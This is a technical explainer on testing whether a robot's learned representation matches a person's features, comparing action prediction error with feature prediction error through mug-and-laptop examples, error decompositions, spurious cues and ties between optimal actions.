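# Action prediction error and feature prediction error as tests of whether a learned representation matches human features

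## What does it mean for a learned representation to match a person's features?

Robots increasingly learn tasks from people. Someone moves a robot arm through a task a few times, corrects its mistakes, or picks the better of two attempts, and an algorithm turns that input into behaviour. The robot bases its decisions on a *representation*, a vector of numbers that it computes from its raw observations. People similarly judge a situation by a few of its aspects, such as how close a cup comes to a computer, and ignore nearly everything else they see.

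Researchers in human-robot interaction call a robot's representation *aligned* with a person's when it captures the features the person relies on. Alignment is hard to check because a robot can copy a person's behaviour well and still base it on the wrong features. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers on robot representations and found only a handful that measured alignment directly.

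### A mug, a laptop and three features

The standard example in this literature is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop. The person who wants the coffee also cares about the mug's distance from the laptop, its height above the table and its angle. These are the person's *features*, and each one can be expressed as a number. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) computes the first as the horizontal distance from the robot's gripper to the laptop, and the second as the gripper's height above the table. The third is the projection of the gripper's "up" direction onto the true vertical, which is 1 for an upright mug and 0 for a mug lying on its side. If the gripper is 30 cm to one side of the laptop and 40 cm in front of it, 15 cm above the table, and holds the mug upright, the features are (0.5, 0.15, 1), with distances in metres.

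The robot's input contains far more than three numbers. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated a version of this scene for *SIRL*, a method for learning representations from people's similarity judgements. In their simulation, each arm movement is represented by 2,037 numbers, which give the positions and rotations of every joint and object at 21 moments. The simulated person judges the movement by the three features above and a fourth, the distance to a human at the table.

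Bobu, Peng and colleagues use separate notation for the robot and the person. The world is in some true state s, which neither sees in full. The robot receives an *observation* o_R, such as camera images and joint angles, and the person receives o_H through eyes and ears. A function φ_R maps the robot's observations to its representation, φ_R(o_R). Another function, φ_H, maps the person's observations to the human features, φ_H(o_H), which in the example is the vector (0.5, 0.15, 1). Both functions can take either a single observation or a history of observations.

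The engineer chooses the form of φ_R. It can pass the observations through unchanged, compute a hand-written list of features, or build a graph of objects and their relations. Often it is a vector of a neural network's internal activations, and then there may be no single entry that corresponds to laptop distance or to anything else a person would name.

A *policy*, π, maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each action. A *reward function*, r, scores situations or whole movements by how much the person wants them. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions the person took in them.

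Many studies write the reward as a weighted sum of the features, θ·φ, where the weights θ represent the person's preferences. Suppose two positions of the mug differ only in their distance from the laptop, 0.5 m and 0.2 m. With a weight of +2 on that feature, the farther position scores 0.6 higher, and with a weight of −2 it scores 0.6 lower. Both weights can be reasonable on different days. Bobu, Liu and colleagues describe a person who wants a full mug well away from the laptop, but a small espresso close to it so that the rest of the table stays clear. The person's preference changes but the feature doesn't, so a robot that already has the right features only needs to relearn a few weights when the day, the task or the user changes. This is the main practical reason for wanting the representation to match the person's features.

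### Two ways of learning from a person

In *imitation learning*, the robot fits a policy, π_R(a | φ_R(o_R)), that outputs the action a person took in each recorded situation. It needs no theory of what the person wants. But the person chose those actions using φ_H(o_H). *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that people act only on the relevant features, so someone reaching for a cup responds to the cup's position and ignores the bowl beside it, although the robot's camera records both. Imitation works if whatever the person responded to is present in φ_R(o_R) or easy to work out from it. If φ_R discards laptop distance, no policy built on it can reproduce the person's detour around the laptop, unless something else in the representation varies with that distance.

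*Reward learning* tries to infer the reasons for a person's behaviour. The robot looks for a reward function under which the person's demonstrations, corrections or comparisons look like sensible choices, then plans its own movements to score well on it. A reward can carry over to situations that nobody demonstrated, but learning one takes a good deal of data and a model of how people choose. The usual model makes the probability of a movement proportional to exp(θ·φ), so that people mostly pick high-reward movements and sometimes make mistakes. The weak point is φ, because the person chose using φ_H while the robot computes reward using φ_R. If the two differ, the best-fitting weights θ describe a preference the person may not have.

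*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how an observer can infer the wrong preference by misjudging what a person knows. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through buildings she doesn't know are unlocked. She goes to the fast-food place, and an observer who assumes she knows about the doors concludes that she likes it better. In a grid-world version, a simulated walker who ignored the shortcuts reached its preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. Standard reward learning confidently inferred that the walker preferred the other goal. An algorithm that also inferred how the walker saw the map got the preference right, and the judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to its results than to those of standard reward learning.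 The mismatch here concerns which routes seem open rather than a missing laptop feature, but both errors arise because the observer interprets behaviour through its own picture of the situation.

Demonstrations are also a poor guide to what φ_H contains. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a single demonstration of a cup kept clear of a laptop also fits other explanations, such as that the person was keeping the cup upright or likes curved paths. Merker and colleagues model a related problem by giving every feature i an attention level β_i as well as a weight θ_i, so that the probability of a movement is proportional to exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i). If the person is so busy keeping the cup level that their attention to the laptop is zero, the laptop term vanishes and every value of its weight fits the data equally well.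 The data then can't distinguish someone who doesn't care about the laptop from someone who cares but was distracted.

### Four requirements

Bobu, Peng and colleagues ask four things of an aligned representation:

- It captures everything relevant. If laptop distance matters to the person, the robot must be able to get at it.
- It leaves out the irrelevant. The colour of the tablecloth should have no bearing on how the mug travels.
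- The person's features are easy to recover from it, with little human time and effort. A representation that needs thousands of labelled examples before it yields laptop distance fails here.
- It allows explanation. A user should be able to find out that the robot is keeping track of the laptop before it sets off with the coffee.

The first two pull against each other. A raw camera image meets the first requirement almost by default, since the laptop, the table and the cup are all somewhere in the pixels, and it fails the second and third about as thoroughly as anything could. Hand-written feature lists tend to fail the other way: short and readable, but missing whatever their designer did not think of. A test that looks only at whether the information is present will therefore flatter a representation that simply keeps everything. (The same paper folds the first three requirements into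 one formula, built on how well a linear map recovers φ_H from φ_R, and treats the fourth as following almost for free.)

### What goes wrong in a new kitchen

All of this can go unnoticed while the robot stays where it trained. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) list what changes when a robot moves from the lab to a home: a broken mug now matters, the layout and objects are new, and the user may have different priorities from the people who supplied the data. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) sorts the possible faults in a representation into three kinds, each of which the mug can illustrate.

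A learned representation may be missing a feature that matters to the person. For example, if the laptop was always at the left end of the table in the training kitchen, the robot might learn to keep right instead of learning to stay away from the laptop. It would appear to avoid the laptop in that kitchen, but in a new kitchen where the laptop is on the right, the robot would carry hot coffee over the laptop.

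A learned representation may be too specific. For example, if a robot tracks distance to a laptop but the person cares about electronics in general, the representation doesn't account for a phone on a new table.

A learned representation may also include features that don't matter to the person. Dai and colleagues describe a kitchen in which a bowl always sits beside the cup during the demonstrations, so "go to the cup" and "go to the spot beside the bowl" fit the recordings equally well. They found that a robot trained with existing imitation methods could rely on the bowl and then fail to make coffee once someone took the bowl away. The bowl is a *spurious cue*, meaning something that correlates with the person's actions in the training data but is irrelevant to what the person wants.

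How much harm a fault does depends on what else is wrong with the representation. The 2026 editing study scored behaviour in small grid-world tasks from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). A method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing and 0.95 when the only problem was a surplus feature. It scored 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening, the laptop-to-electronics kind of repair, and also when one feature was missing and another was surplus. An irrelevant feature can therefore be almost harmless on its own but harmful when another feature is missing.

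Spurious cues also occur outside toy kitchens. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the training data, but each occurred more often with one background colour. The analysis traced the robot's failures to demonstrations that paired horizontal pulling with a white background, and rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%. In driving, a policy that receives the car's speed as an input can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) collects such cases, calls them "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", and notes that each has so far needed its own fix or burdensome extra questions to an expert.

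### Where "ground truth" comes from

Checking whether a learned representation matches a person's features requires knowing those features, and nobody knows them for real people. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) had 876 corrections from 120 users but could not compare what their system learned with what those users valued, because the users' values are not observable. They instead used two proxy tasks, predicting the user's goal and predicting corrections.

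Asking people directly for feature values does not help much. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues reject having a person label thousands of scenes with values such as "laptop closeness: 0.7", because it takes far too many labels and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences. A feature's name does not fully define it either. Bobu (2023), in a dissertation also titled *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, observes that what counts as "close" to a laptop varies with the person and the context.

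Researchers avoid this problem by simulating the human. *SIRL* simulates the person with a short program that takes three movements of the arm, computes the four feature values of each, and reports which two movements have the closest values. The robot receives these answers but never the formulas for the features. The experimenters wrote the formulas, so they can later compare them with what the robot learned. *Ground-truth features* are human features whose formulas the experimenter knows, usually because the human is simulated.

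In studies with live participants, too, the experimenters often choose the features. Merker and colleagues told their 12 participants all four objectives at the start and reminded them before each condition. The 12 people in the 2026 editing study watched the robot's movement next to a goal movement that was optimal for a preference fixed in advance, and typed corrections to bring the robot's movement closer to the goal. Bobu, Liu and colleagues explained the two features of interest to their 10 users, and concede that in doing so they almost "engineered" those users' internal representation. This is a sensible way to run a controlled experiment, but the "ground truth" in these studies is a set of features the experimenter supplied. A good score against it doesn't show whether the robot would have found the features that the same people use at home, which has to be tested with other methods.

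There are two candidate tests of whether a learned representation matches a person's features. *Action prediction error* is the average gap between the action predicted from the representation and the action the person took, measured on held-out demonstrations. It requires only recorded behaviour. *Feature prediction error* is the squared error of a simple model that predicts the ground-truth features from the frozen representation, also measured on held-out examples, so it can be computed only when those features are known.

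## What does action prediction error measure?

To compute action prediction error, the experimenter holds the representation φ_R fixed and fits a separate model that predicts the person's recorded action in each situation from the representation alone. They then run this model on demonstrations that weren't used to fit it and average the gap between its predictions and the person's actions.

*FlexiWorld* (Ren, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block across a flat surface. A linear model received a frozen image encoder's encodings of the current picture and a goal picture, and predicted an expert's next five actions. It learned from 80% of the recorded episodes, and its predictions on the other 20% accounted for 36% to 49% of the variation in the expert's actions, depending on how far away the goal was.

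If the representation kept learning during the test, a good score could reflect what it picked up there, which is why it has to be frozen. The predictor is usually simple for a similar reason, since a large network might do most of the work itself. A *linear probe* is a linear regression or linear classifier fitted on a frozen representation to test what can be read out of it. *OnlyAct* (2026) restricts its predictor to a linear probe so that differences in score come from the representations. *ELA* (2026) shows the problem this solves. Its method already predicted actions better than its rivals did, but each method had its own decoder, and the decoders could have made the difference. Refitting an identical linear probe on every frozen representation gave a squared error of 0.015 for the best version of ELA and between 0.024 and 0.059 for the four alternatives. (That test used only 20 held-out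 samples, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little trust.)

Scoring on new demonstrations matters because representations can rank differently there than on the training data. In *SCAR* (2026), the representation with the lowest training error, 0.077, had an error of 0.149 on held-out recordings, while another with a training error of 0.079 had a lower held-out error of 0.134. Holding out whole demonstrations is safer than holding out scattered moments, because neighbouring moments in a recording are nearly identical and would end up in both the training and held-out data.

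### Squared error, log loss and accuracy

Let z_i = φ_R(o_i) be the representation of held-out situation i, a_i the action the person took there, and N the number of held-out situations. For continuous actions, such as the velocity of a robot arm, the usual score is the *squared error* of a predictor g:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖a_i − g(z_i)‖²

This number depends on the units of the actions, so many studies rescale it to R² = 1 − Σ‖a_i − g(z_i)‖² / Σ‖a_i − ā‖², where ā is the average action. A perfect predictor has an R² of 1. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a predictor that always outputs the average action has an R² of 0, and that R² heavily penalizes predictions that are too small. If actions average zero and every prediction has the right direction but a tenth of the right size, R² is only 0.19.

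For a choice among separate actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, the predictor gives each action a probability q(a | z). The *log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ ln q(a_i | z_i)

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of situations in which the person took the action with the highest predicted probability. Top-1 error is one minus this share.

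Suppose the mug can go left, straight on or right, and the predictor gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the person goes left, the prediction counts as correct when measuring accuracy, and the log loss is 0.69. If the predictor had given left a probability of 0.9, accuracy would be the same, but the log loss would be only 0.11. Accuracy is easier to explain, but it doesn't measure how confident the predictor was.

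### Where the error comes from

A squared error can be split exactly into parts with different causes. Let m(z) be the person's average action over all situations that have the representation z. The gap between action and prediction is then

a − g(z) = (a − m(z)) + (m(z) − g(z))

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. Among situations with the same z, m(z) − g(z) is constant and a − m(z) averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes on average. What remains is

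E‖a − g(z)‖² = E[Var(a | z)] + E‖m(z) − g(z)‖²

The variance is the spread of the person's actions given the representation z, and no predictor whose only input is z can have an error below it. The rest of the error comes from the predictor.

Suppose the laptop is equally often on the left and on the right of the mug's path, and the person always steers 10 cm to the other side. If the representation leaves out the laptop's side, the same z goes with +10 and −10 equally often. The best possible prediction is then 0, with an average squared error of 100 cm². A badly fitted predictor that outputs 3 has an average squared error of 109 cm², of which 9 comes from the poor fit. If the representation includes the laptop's side, the error can be zero.

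The spread can be split again, because the robot computes z from its observation o:

E[Var(a | z)] = E[Var(a | o)] + E‖E[a | o] − m(z)‖²

Var(a | o) is the person's inconsistency, or how much their actions vary when the robot observes the same thing. It can come from shaky hands, lapses of attention, free choices between equally good routes, and reactions to things the robot's sensors miss. The other part is the information the representation lost. If the person in the example also wobbles with a standard deviation of 2 cm, inconsistency adds 4 cm², and the total becomes 4 + 100 + 9 = 113 cm².

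Action prediction error is the sum of all three parts, so a high score may mean that the representation dropped information, that the person was erratic, or that the predictor was poor. Only the first is a fault of the representation. Predictors also tend to do worse with larger representations when demonstrations are scarce. In ordinary linear regression with d inputs, N examples and noise of variance σ², the predictor's own error is roughly σ²d/N. With 1,000 examples and the wobble's variance of 4 cm², that is 0.04 cm² for 10 inputs and 0.4 cm² for 100. A linear predictor also misses information that the representation encodes nonlinearly, so Ren and colleagues say that their probes measure only what this kind of regression can access.

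Comparing two representations on the same demonstrations avoids part of the difficulty, because the person's inconsistency is the same for both. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) compared continuous codes for robot movements with versions rounded to a fixed set of values. The rounded codes had a higher error for both of the older methods it tested, probably because rounding removed information about the actions.

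Log loss splits in the same way. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, prove this for a robot that knows its current state S and receives a goal G in compressed form, as a representation Z:

Log loss = H(A | S, G) + modelling error + I(A; G | S, Z)

The entropy H(A | S, G) is how unpredictable the action A remains when the state S and goal G are known, so it corresponds to the person's inconsistency. The modelling error comes from the predictor. The mutual information I(A; G | S, Z) is how much information the full goal adds about the action once the state and the representation Z are known. Hyeon and colleagues call a representation *action-sufficient* when this is zero.

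No part of either sum can be negative (for log loss, as long as the actions are discrete), so the lost information is never larger than the total error. A low score therefore proves that the representation holds enough information to predict these actions, in these situations, for this task, even if nobody knows how consistent the person was. A high score is much less conclusive, because the person's inconsistency can also raise it.

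### Finding what players rely on from their moves alone

None of these formulas contains the person's features, φ_H, so researchers can compute action prediction error for real people. This is its main attraction.

The best case for the approach comes from video games. *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) uses action prediction to work out which parts of the screen people rely on when they play Atari games. The recordings cover four amateur players and about three to six hours of play per game. The games ran almost frame by frame, at no more than 20 frames per second, so that slow reactions would not pair an action with the wrong frame.

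Their system encodes the last four frames as a grid of 26 by 20 positions. A network then produces a mask that keeps some positions and hides the rest. Content from another, randomly chosen moment of the game fills the hidden positions, and an action predictor guesses the player's move from this mixture. Training penalises wrong guesses and masks that keep many positions, so the mask shrinks towards the parts of the screen needed to predict the move.

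The masks typically kept between 1% and 10% of the grid, yet accuracy on held-out moments barely fell:

| Game | Possible actions | Accuracy without a mask | Accuracy with a strong mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 9 | 55.3% | 53.3% |
| Freeway | 3 | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 9 | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Seaquest | 18 | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The drop in each row matters more than the level. For instance, 94.5% accuracy in Freeway could be unremarkable if players pressed the same one of its three buttons most of the time.

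The masks also seem to keep sensible features. In Ms. Pac-Man, they kept a nearby ghost that the player did not clearly look at but may have seen in peripheral vision. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they kept the cars while the chicken stood still and the road ahead while it walked.

Krauss and Yairi deliberately predicted the action from the current situation alone. *PRISM* predicts it from the situations before and after the action, and reaches an R² of 0.61 to 0.99 on consecutive steps. This is an easier problem because the later situation contains the effects of the action. Krauss and Yairi note that such a predictor uses every feature that is evidence of the action, whereas predicting from the current situation alone favours the features that probably caused the decision.

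They checked the masks against eye-tracking data from the same players, using a score on which a random mask gets 1. In the first version of the study, with five games, masks from human play scored 4.40 and masks from artificial players scored 3.55. In a revised version with six games, the difference was smaller, 3.75 against 3.25, and could be chance (p = 0.065). Simply marking the centre of the screen scored 2.92.

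A stronger test was to train new agents on only the part of the grid that the human-derived masks kept, about 16%. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with the full screen scores 1, these agents averaged 1.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full-screen agent. Agents with inverted masks scored 0.68, and agents that saw only the places where people were predicted to look scored 0.52. So the masks kept information that is useful for playing, even though no one had named any features.

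It is less certain that the players used that information. The first version concluded that the method reveals people's covert attention, meaning what they attend to without looking at it. The revised version allows that players may never have attended to some of the selected features. It also lists weaknesses in the data: the analysis pools all four players, and it splits the recordings by individual moments, so near-identical moments could appear in both training and test data. The masks show which parts of the screen are *sufficient* to predict the players' moves, but other parts might have been sufficient too.

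### Features that leave no trace in the actions

A representation can lack some of the person's features and still have the same action prediction error, even if every situation has exactly one best action.

Suppose the person demonstrates with an empty mug and doesn't mind passing over the laptop. Their actions then depend on the mug's height and angle but not on its distance from the laptop. A representation that drops laptop distance loses no information about these actions, so it can score as well as one that keeps it. More demonstrations with the empty mug won't reveal the difference. It appears only when the mug is full, and the robot may already be carrying coffee over the laptop by then.

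A different problem arises when two features always vary together, like the cup and the bowl in Dai and colleagues' kitchen. Suppose the bowl is always 20 cm to the right of the cup. Then a cup rule ("reach to the cup"), a bowl rule ("reach 20 cm to the left of the bowl") and any blend of the two fit every recording. If someone later puts the cup at 30 cm along the counter and the bowl at 90 cm, the cup rule still reaches to 30 cm, but the bowl rule reaches to 70 cm and an equal blend reaches to 50 cm, where there is no object.

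Dai and colleagues prove the general point for linear predictors. Let X be the matrix of recorded inputs, W the weights the person uses, and XW the resulting actions. If the inputs are redundant, there are non-zero weights V for which XV = 0. The weights W + V then give the same actions as W on all the recorded data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen don't help, because the bowl is next to the cup in those too.

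They say that any correlation between inputs causes this, which is too strong. An exact tie requires one input to be a perfect linear combination of others, or more inputs than examples. With a looser correlation, the right weights will eventually fit best, given enough recordings in which the bowl is out of its usual place. But a camera image has so many pixels that a handful of demonstrations easily produces an exact tie.

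Scoring features one at a time does not solve these problems and adds another. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, split the internal activations of seven robot policies into thousands of separate features and gave each an "action predictiveness" score. For feature j with activation f_j, they fit a line from that one number to the robot's upcoming actions, Â = β₀ + β₁f_j, and report the R². The averages per model were between 0.001 and 0.016, so a typical feature accounted for at most 1.6% of the variation in the actions. (These are the policies' own actions rather than a person's, but the arithmetic is the same.)

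A feature with a score this low can still be important, because features often matter only in combination. In the mug example, suppose the laptop is equally often on either side. The laptop's distance determines whether the person has to swerve, and its side determines the direction. At any distance, swerves to the left and right cancel out, so distance alone has an R² of 0 for the sideways movement even though the person depends on it. Mai and colleagues argue that a high score indicates that a feature is relevant to control, but not necessarily that it anticipates the future.

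### Judging a situation and acting in it take different information

Laptop distance is typical of the features people use to judge situations, which determine how good a position is but not which way to move. Hyeon and colleagues formalize this difference in a proof. Their simplest example is a robot on a number line that can step one place left or right and has to reach a goal. The *value* of its position s, meaning the best total reward it can still collect, depends only on the distance to the goal g, |s − g|. A robot at 5 is equally well placed for a goal at 4 or 6, but it has to step left to reach 4 and right to reach 6.

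A representation that contains only the distance therefore predicts value perfectly. If both directions are equally common, it predicts actions no better than chance, with a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The signed difference s − g predicts both value and actions perfectly. The sign alone predicts every action on the way to the goal but contains no information about the distance.

In the mug example, the person's features, (0.5, 0.15, 1), are of the judging kind. A representation containing only those three numbers would match the features perfectly but still have a high action prediction error, because it doesn't include the laptop's location. The error would be low for a representation containing only the direction of the next movement, even though that representation has none of the person's features.

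Hyeon and colleagues tested the distinction in a 4 × 4 grid world with two cubes to pick up and place, which is small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Across the many goal representations they compared, success at the task depended far more on how much information a representation had lost about actions than on how much it had lost about value. Representations that kept only the signs of the distances tended to succeed, while one that kept only the value could not distinguish goals that needed different actions.

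They found the same pattern in larger simulated manipulation tasks, where a planner passes subgoals to a controller that chooses the movements. In one task with three cubes, the success rate was 16% when the subgoal representation came from learning to predict value and 41% when it came from learning to predict actions. In a version with camera images, the rates were 5% and 53%.

Passing on the uncompressed subgoal loses no information about actions, yet it gave only 23% on the three-cube task. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes subgoals hard for the planner to predict. An action-sufficient representation can carry any amount of irrelevant detail, so a low action prediction error is not evidence that the representation leaves out what the person ignores.

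## Why does action prediction error mislead when several actions are optimal?

Action prediction error compares each prediction with the action the person took, but other actions would often have served the person just as well. The *optimal action set* of a situation contains every action that leads to the highest achievable total reward. When the set contains more than one action, the error partly measures how well the predictor guesses which of them the person picks, and that choice may have nothing to do with what the person wants.

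### An obstacle straight ahead

Suppose an obstacle stands directly in the mug's path, with equal room on both sides. People steer left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half, because going straight on (0) would hit the obstacle. A predictor that always outputs the same number c has an average squared error of

½(−1 − c)² + ½(1 − c)² = 1 + c²

The mean squared error is lowest at c = 0, so the predictor with the best score steers the mug into the obstacle every time. A predictor that always outputs +1 has an error of 2 and never hits the obstacle. Picking −1 or +1 at random, as people do, also gives an error of 2, because the guess is wrong half the time and each wrong guess has a squared error of 4.

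Log loss avoids this mistake because it scores probabilities instead of a single number. The best predictor gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each and straight on 0, for a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. But log loss still penalises some safe behaviour. A predictor that gives right a probability of 0.99 and left 0.01 has a log loss of 2.31, although a robot that followed it would almost always pass on the right without a collision.

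Accuracy has a similar problem. If a person takes a shortest route from the bottom-left square of a 4 × 4 grid to the top-right square, "right" and "up" are both optimal until they reach the top row or the right-hand column, after which only one action is. If the person breaks ties at random, an optimal policy matches 50% of their actions at the tied squares and 100% at the others. On average, about 4.1 of the six steps start from a tied square, so the optimal policy scores about 66% overall. A policy that always goes right never reaches the goal but still scores 50%.

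Even that gap disappears if the person habitually goes right first, taking three steps along the bottom row and then three up the right-hand column. An optimal policy that prefers to go up matches only the last three steps, and the policy that always goes right matches only the first three, so both score 50%.

### How low can the error go?

When k optimal actions are equally likely and nothing reveals which one the person will choose, no predictor can have an expected accuracy above 1/k or an expected log loss below ln k. For three actions the limits are 33% and 1.10, and for four they are 25% and 1.39.

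The floor for squared error is the variance of the optimal actions, so it also depends on how far apart they are. If people pass the obstacle at ±0.5 instead of ±1, the floor falls from 1 to 0.25, although their choice is no easier to predict. Rescaling to R² doesn't help, because the floor at the obstacle equals the total variance of the actions, so even a perfect representation has an R² of 0.

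The number of options can be large. In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) built a simulated task in which a robot arm must reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles. There are 24 possible routes. Because the data contain four demonstrations of each, a predictor that must guess the whole route in advance will be right once in 24 attempts on average, and its average log loss can't fall below ln 24, or 3.18.

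Most steps in a recording may involve no choice. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation task in which several actions are valid at the junctions, but most of the route has only one sensible action. If one step in ten has two equally good actions, the best possible accuracy is 95% and the best possible log loss is 0.07. An experimenter who saw only these averages could easily miss that the predictor was guessing at every junction.

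### How a wall colour can beat the obstacle's position

Ties between optimal actions can put a worse representation ahead of a better one, because they don't always add the same amount to every score.

Suppose the recordings come from rooms with blue or green walls. People went right in 90% of the blue rooms and left in 90% of the green ones, perhaps because different people made the recordings in each. Wall colour is then a spurious cue. The *task representation* contains everything people care about, including the obstacle's position, but not the wall colour. The *wall representation* contains the wall colour but not the obstacle's position.

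With the task representation, left and right remain equally likely, so the best squared error is 1 and the best log loss is 0.693. With the wall representation, the average action in a blue room is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the squared error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the log loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The wall representation has clearly lower error on both measures, although it lacks the feature that people need to avoid a collision.

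The task representation omits the wall colour, which the camera records and which helps to predict the action. Under the earlier split of the error into its sources, the omission counts as lost information, even though the colour is informative about people's habits rather than their goals.

The wall representation can keep its lead even when the obstacle moves. Suppose that in 20% of the recordings the obstacle stands off to one side, so that only the other side is open, and that wall colour is unrelated to which side that is. The best achievable scores over all the recordings are then:

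| Representation | Squared error | Log loss | Accuracy | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.80 | 0.55 | 60% | 0% |
| Wall | 0.59 | 0.47 | 82% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the robot steers to the side with the higher probability, or to either side if the probabilities are equal. The wall representation causes a collision in half of the situations where only one side is open, but it scores better on all three measures of action prediction. Its squared error is lower as long as fewer than about 31% of the recordings have only one open side.

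A weaker cue gives a smaller advantage. If wall colour matches the chosen side with probability q, the squared error at the tied obstacle is 4q(1 − q). This is 0.96 for a cue that matches 60% of the time, compared with 1 for a cue that matches half the time, and even this small difference could change the result of a close comparison.

### When the ranking can be trusted

The ranking can't reverse in this way if people's tie-breaks are independent of everything that either representation encodes. Let K be the optimal action set, A the person's action and Z the representation. Suppose that once K is known, Z says nothing more about which member of K the person will choose. The best achievable log loss is then

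H(A | Z) = H(A | K) + I(A; K | Z)

The entropy H(A | K) is the lowest possible error given how people break ties between optimal actions. It equals the average of ln k if they choose evenly among the k optimal actions. It doesn't depend on Z, so it is the same for both representations. The mutual information I(A; K | Z) is how much the error would fall if the predictor were also given the set of optimal actions. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from how much information about the optimal actions each representation has lost.

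Squared error splits in a similar way, but its second part depends only on the *average* of the optimal actions. Suppose half of the situations have an obstacle straight ahead, and people swerve left (-1) or right (+1) equally often. In the other half the path is clear, and people go straight (0). The average action is 0 in both cases, so a representation has a squared error of 0.5 whether or not it can tell them apart. Log loss is 0.35 if it can and 1.04 if it can't. So even when people break ties at random, squared error can miss that a representation has lost all information about the obstacle.

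An experimenter who simulates the human can guarantee independence by breaking ties with a random number generator, but real people may not break ties independently. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* found that participants in Switzerland avoided each other on the right in more than 95% of trials in a virtual corridor. In an earlier real-life experiment in France, 81% of people went right. *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model* describes a tendency to go left in Japan.

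If someone pooled equal numbers of recordings of walkers from a keep-right country and a keep-left country, with 95% of people following the custom in each, any feature that identified the country, such as the writing on a sign, would lower the best log loss from 0.69 to 0.20. Whether that feature is a spurious cue depends on the situation. When other people keep right, stepping left risks a collision, so the country matters to what a walker should do. If people follow the same habit when walking around a pillar, the country predicts the action but makes no difference to the outcome.

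A small shift in the target's position can also break an exact tie. *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* found that people going around an obstacle chose the left side once the target was as little as 15 cm left of the middle. A representation that records the target's position precisely can therefore predict the side for a legitimate reason. But if the obstacle is halfway along a 6 m walk and people clear it by 50 cm, the route on the right is only 5 cm longer, while the squared error for predicting the wrong side is still the full 4.

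### A bad predictor can hide a good representation

The predictor causes the collision in the first example. The task representation contains the obstacle's position, but a predictor that outputs one number and minimises squared error has to output the average of left and right. This failure is called *mode averaging*, where a *mode* is one of the separate clusters of actions that people take in the same situation.

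*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem on a surgical robot. The robot could grasp tissue in either of two ways, but the average of the two led into a delicate region it had to avoid. A regression policy steered into that region in all 20 attempts. A policy that had learned only one of the grasps succeeded in 17 of 20, and a policy that used both equally often succeeded in 19. All three received the same four-number observation, so missing information did not cause the regression policy's failure. If the demonstrators used both grasps equally often and performed each one consistently, then by the arithmetic of the obstacle example, the regression policy would have about half the squared error of the single-grasp policy, despite never succeeding.

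But averaging is often harmless. On 28 common robot-learning benchmarks, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared regression with policies that learn a whole distribution of actions. With matching network designs, the distribution-learning policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that needed high precision. On Push-T, where a policy must push a T-shaped block into place, replacing one policy's sampled actions with the average of 64 samples lowered its score only from 0.97 to 0.95.

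Pan and colleagues conclude that the policies did not learn distinct modes. They show that a trained policy's sampled actions all went to one side of the block even where both sides were equally good. But the people who supplied the data may have used both sides. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 10 policies on Push-T after pairing every demonstration with its mirror image so that both directions were equally common. All 10 still strongly favoured one direction.

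The recordings themselves give better evidence. Datres and colleagues looked for separate clusters among the actions that followed similar situations and estimated an average of 1.00 to 1.07 modes per situation for Push-T. Most of the other simulated benchmarks they checked were also close to 1, and the highest estimate was 1.23. Estimates for the tissue-grasping data reached 2.27. Ties therefore seem rare in the most widely used benchmarks, at least when averaged over all situations. Datres and colleagues note that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or at branching points, and an average over thousands of ordinary moments would hide it.

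### Scoring against every optimal action

One repair is to measure the distance from the prediction to the nearest optimal action instead of to the action the person took:

error(â) = min ‖â − a‖² over all a in K

At the obstacle, −1 and +1 both score 0 and going straight scores 1, so the ranking of the predictors now matches their safety.

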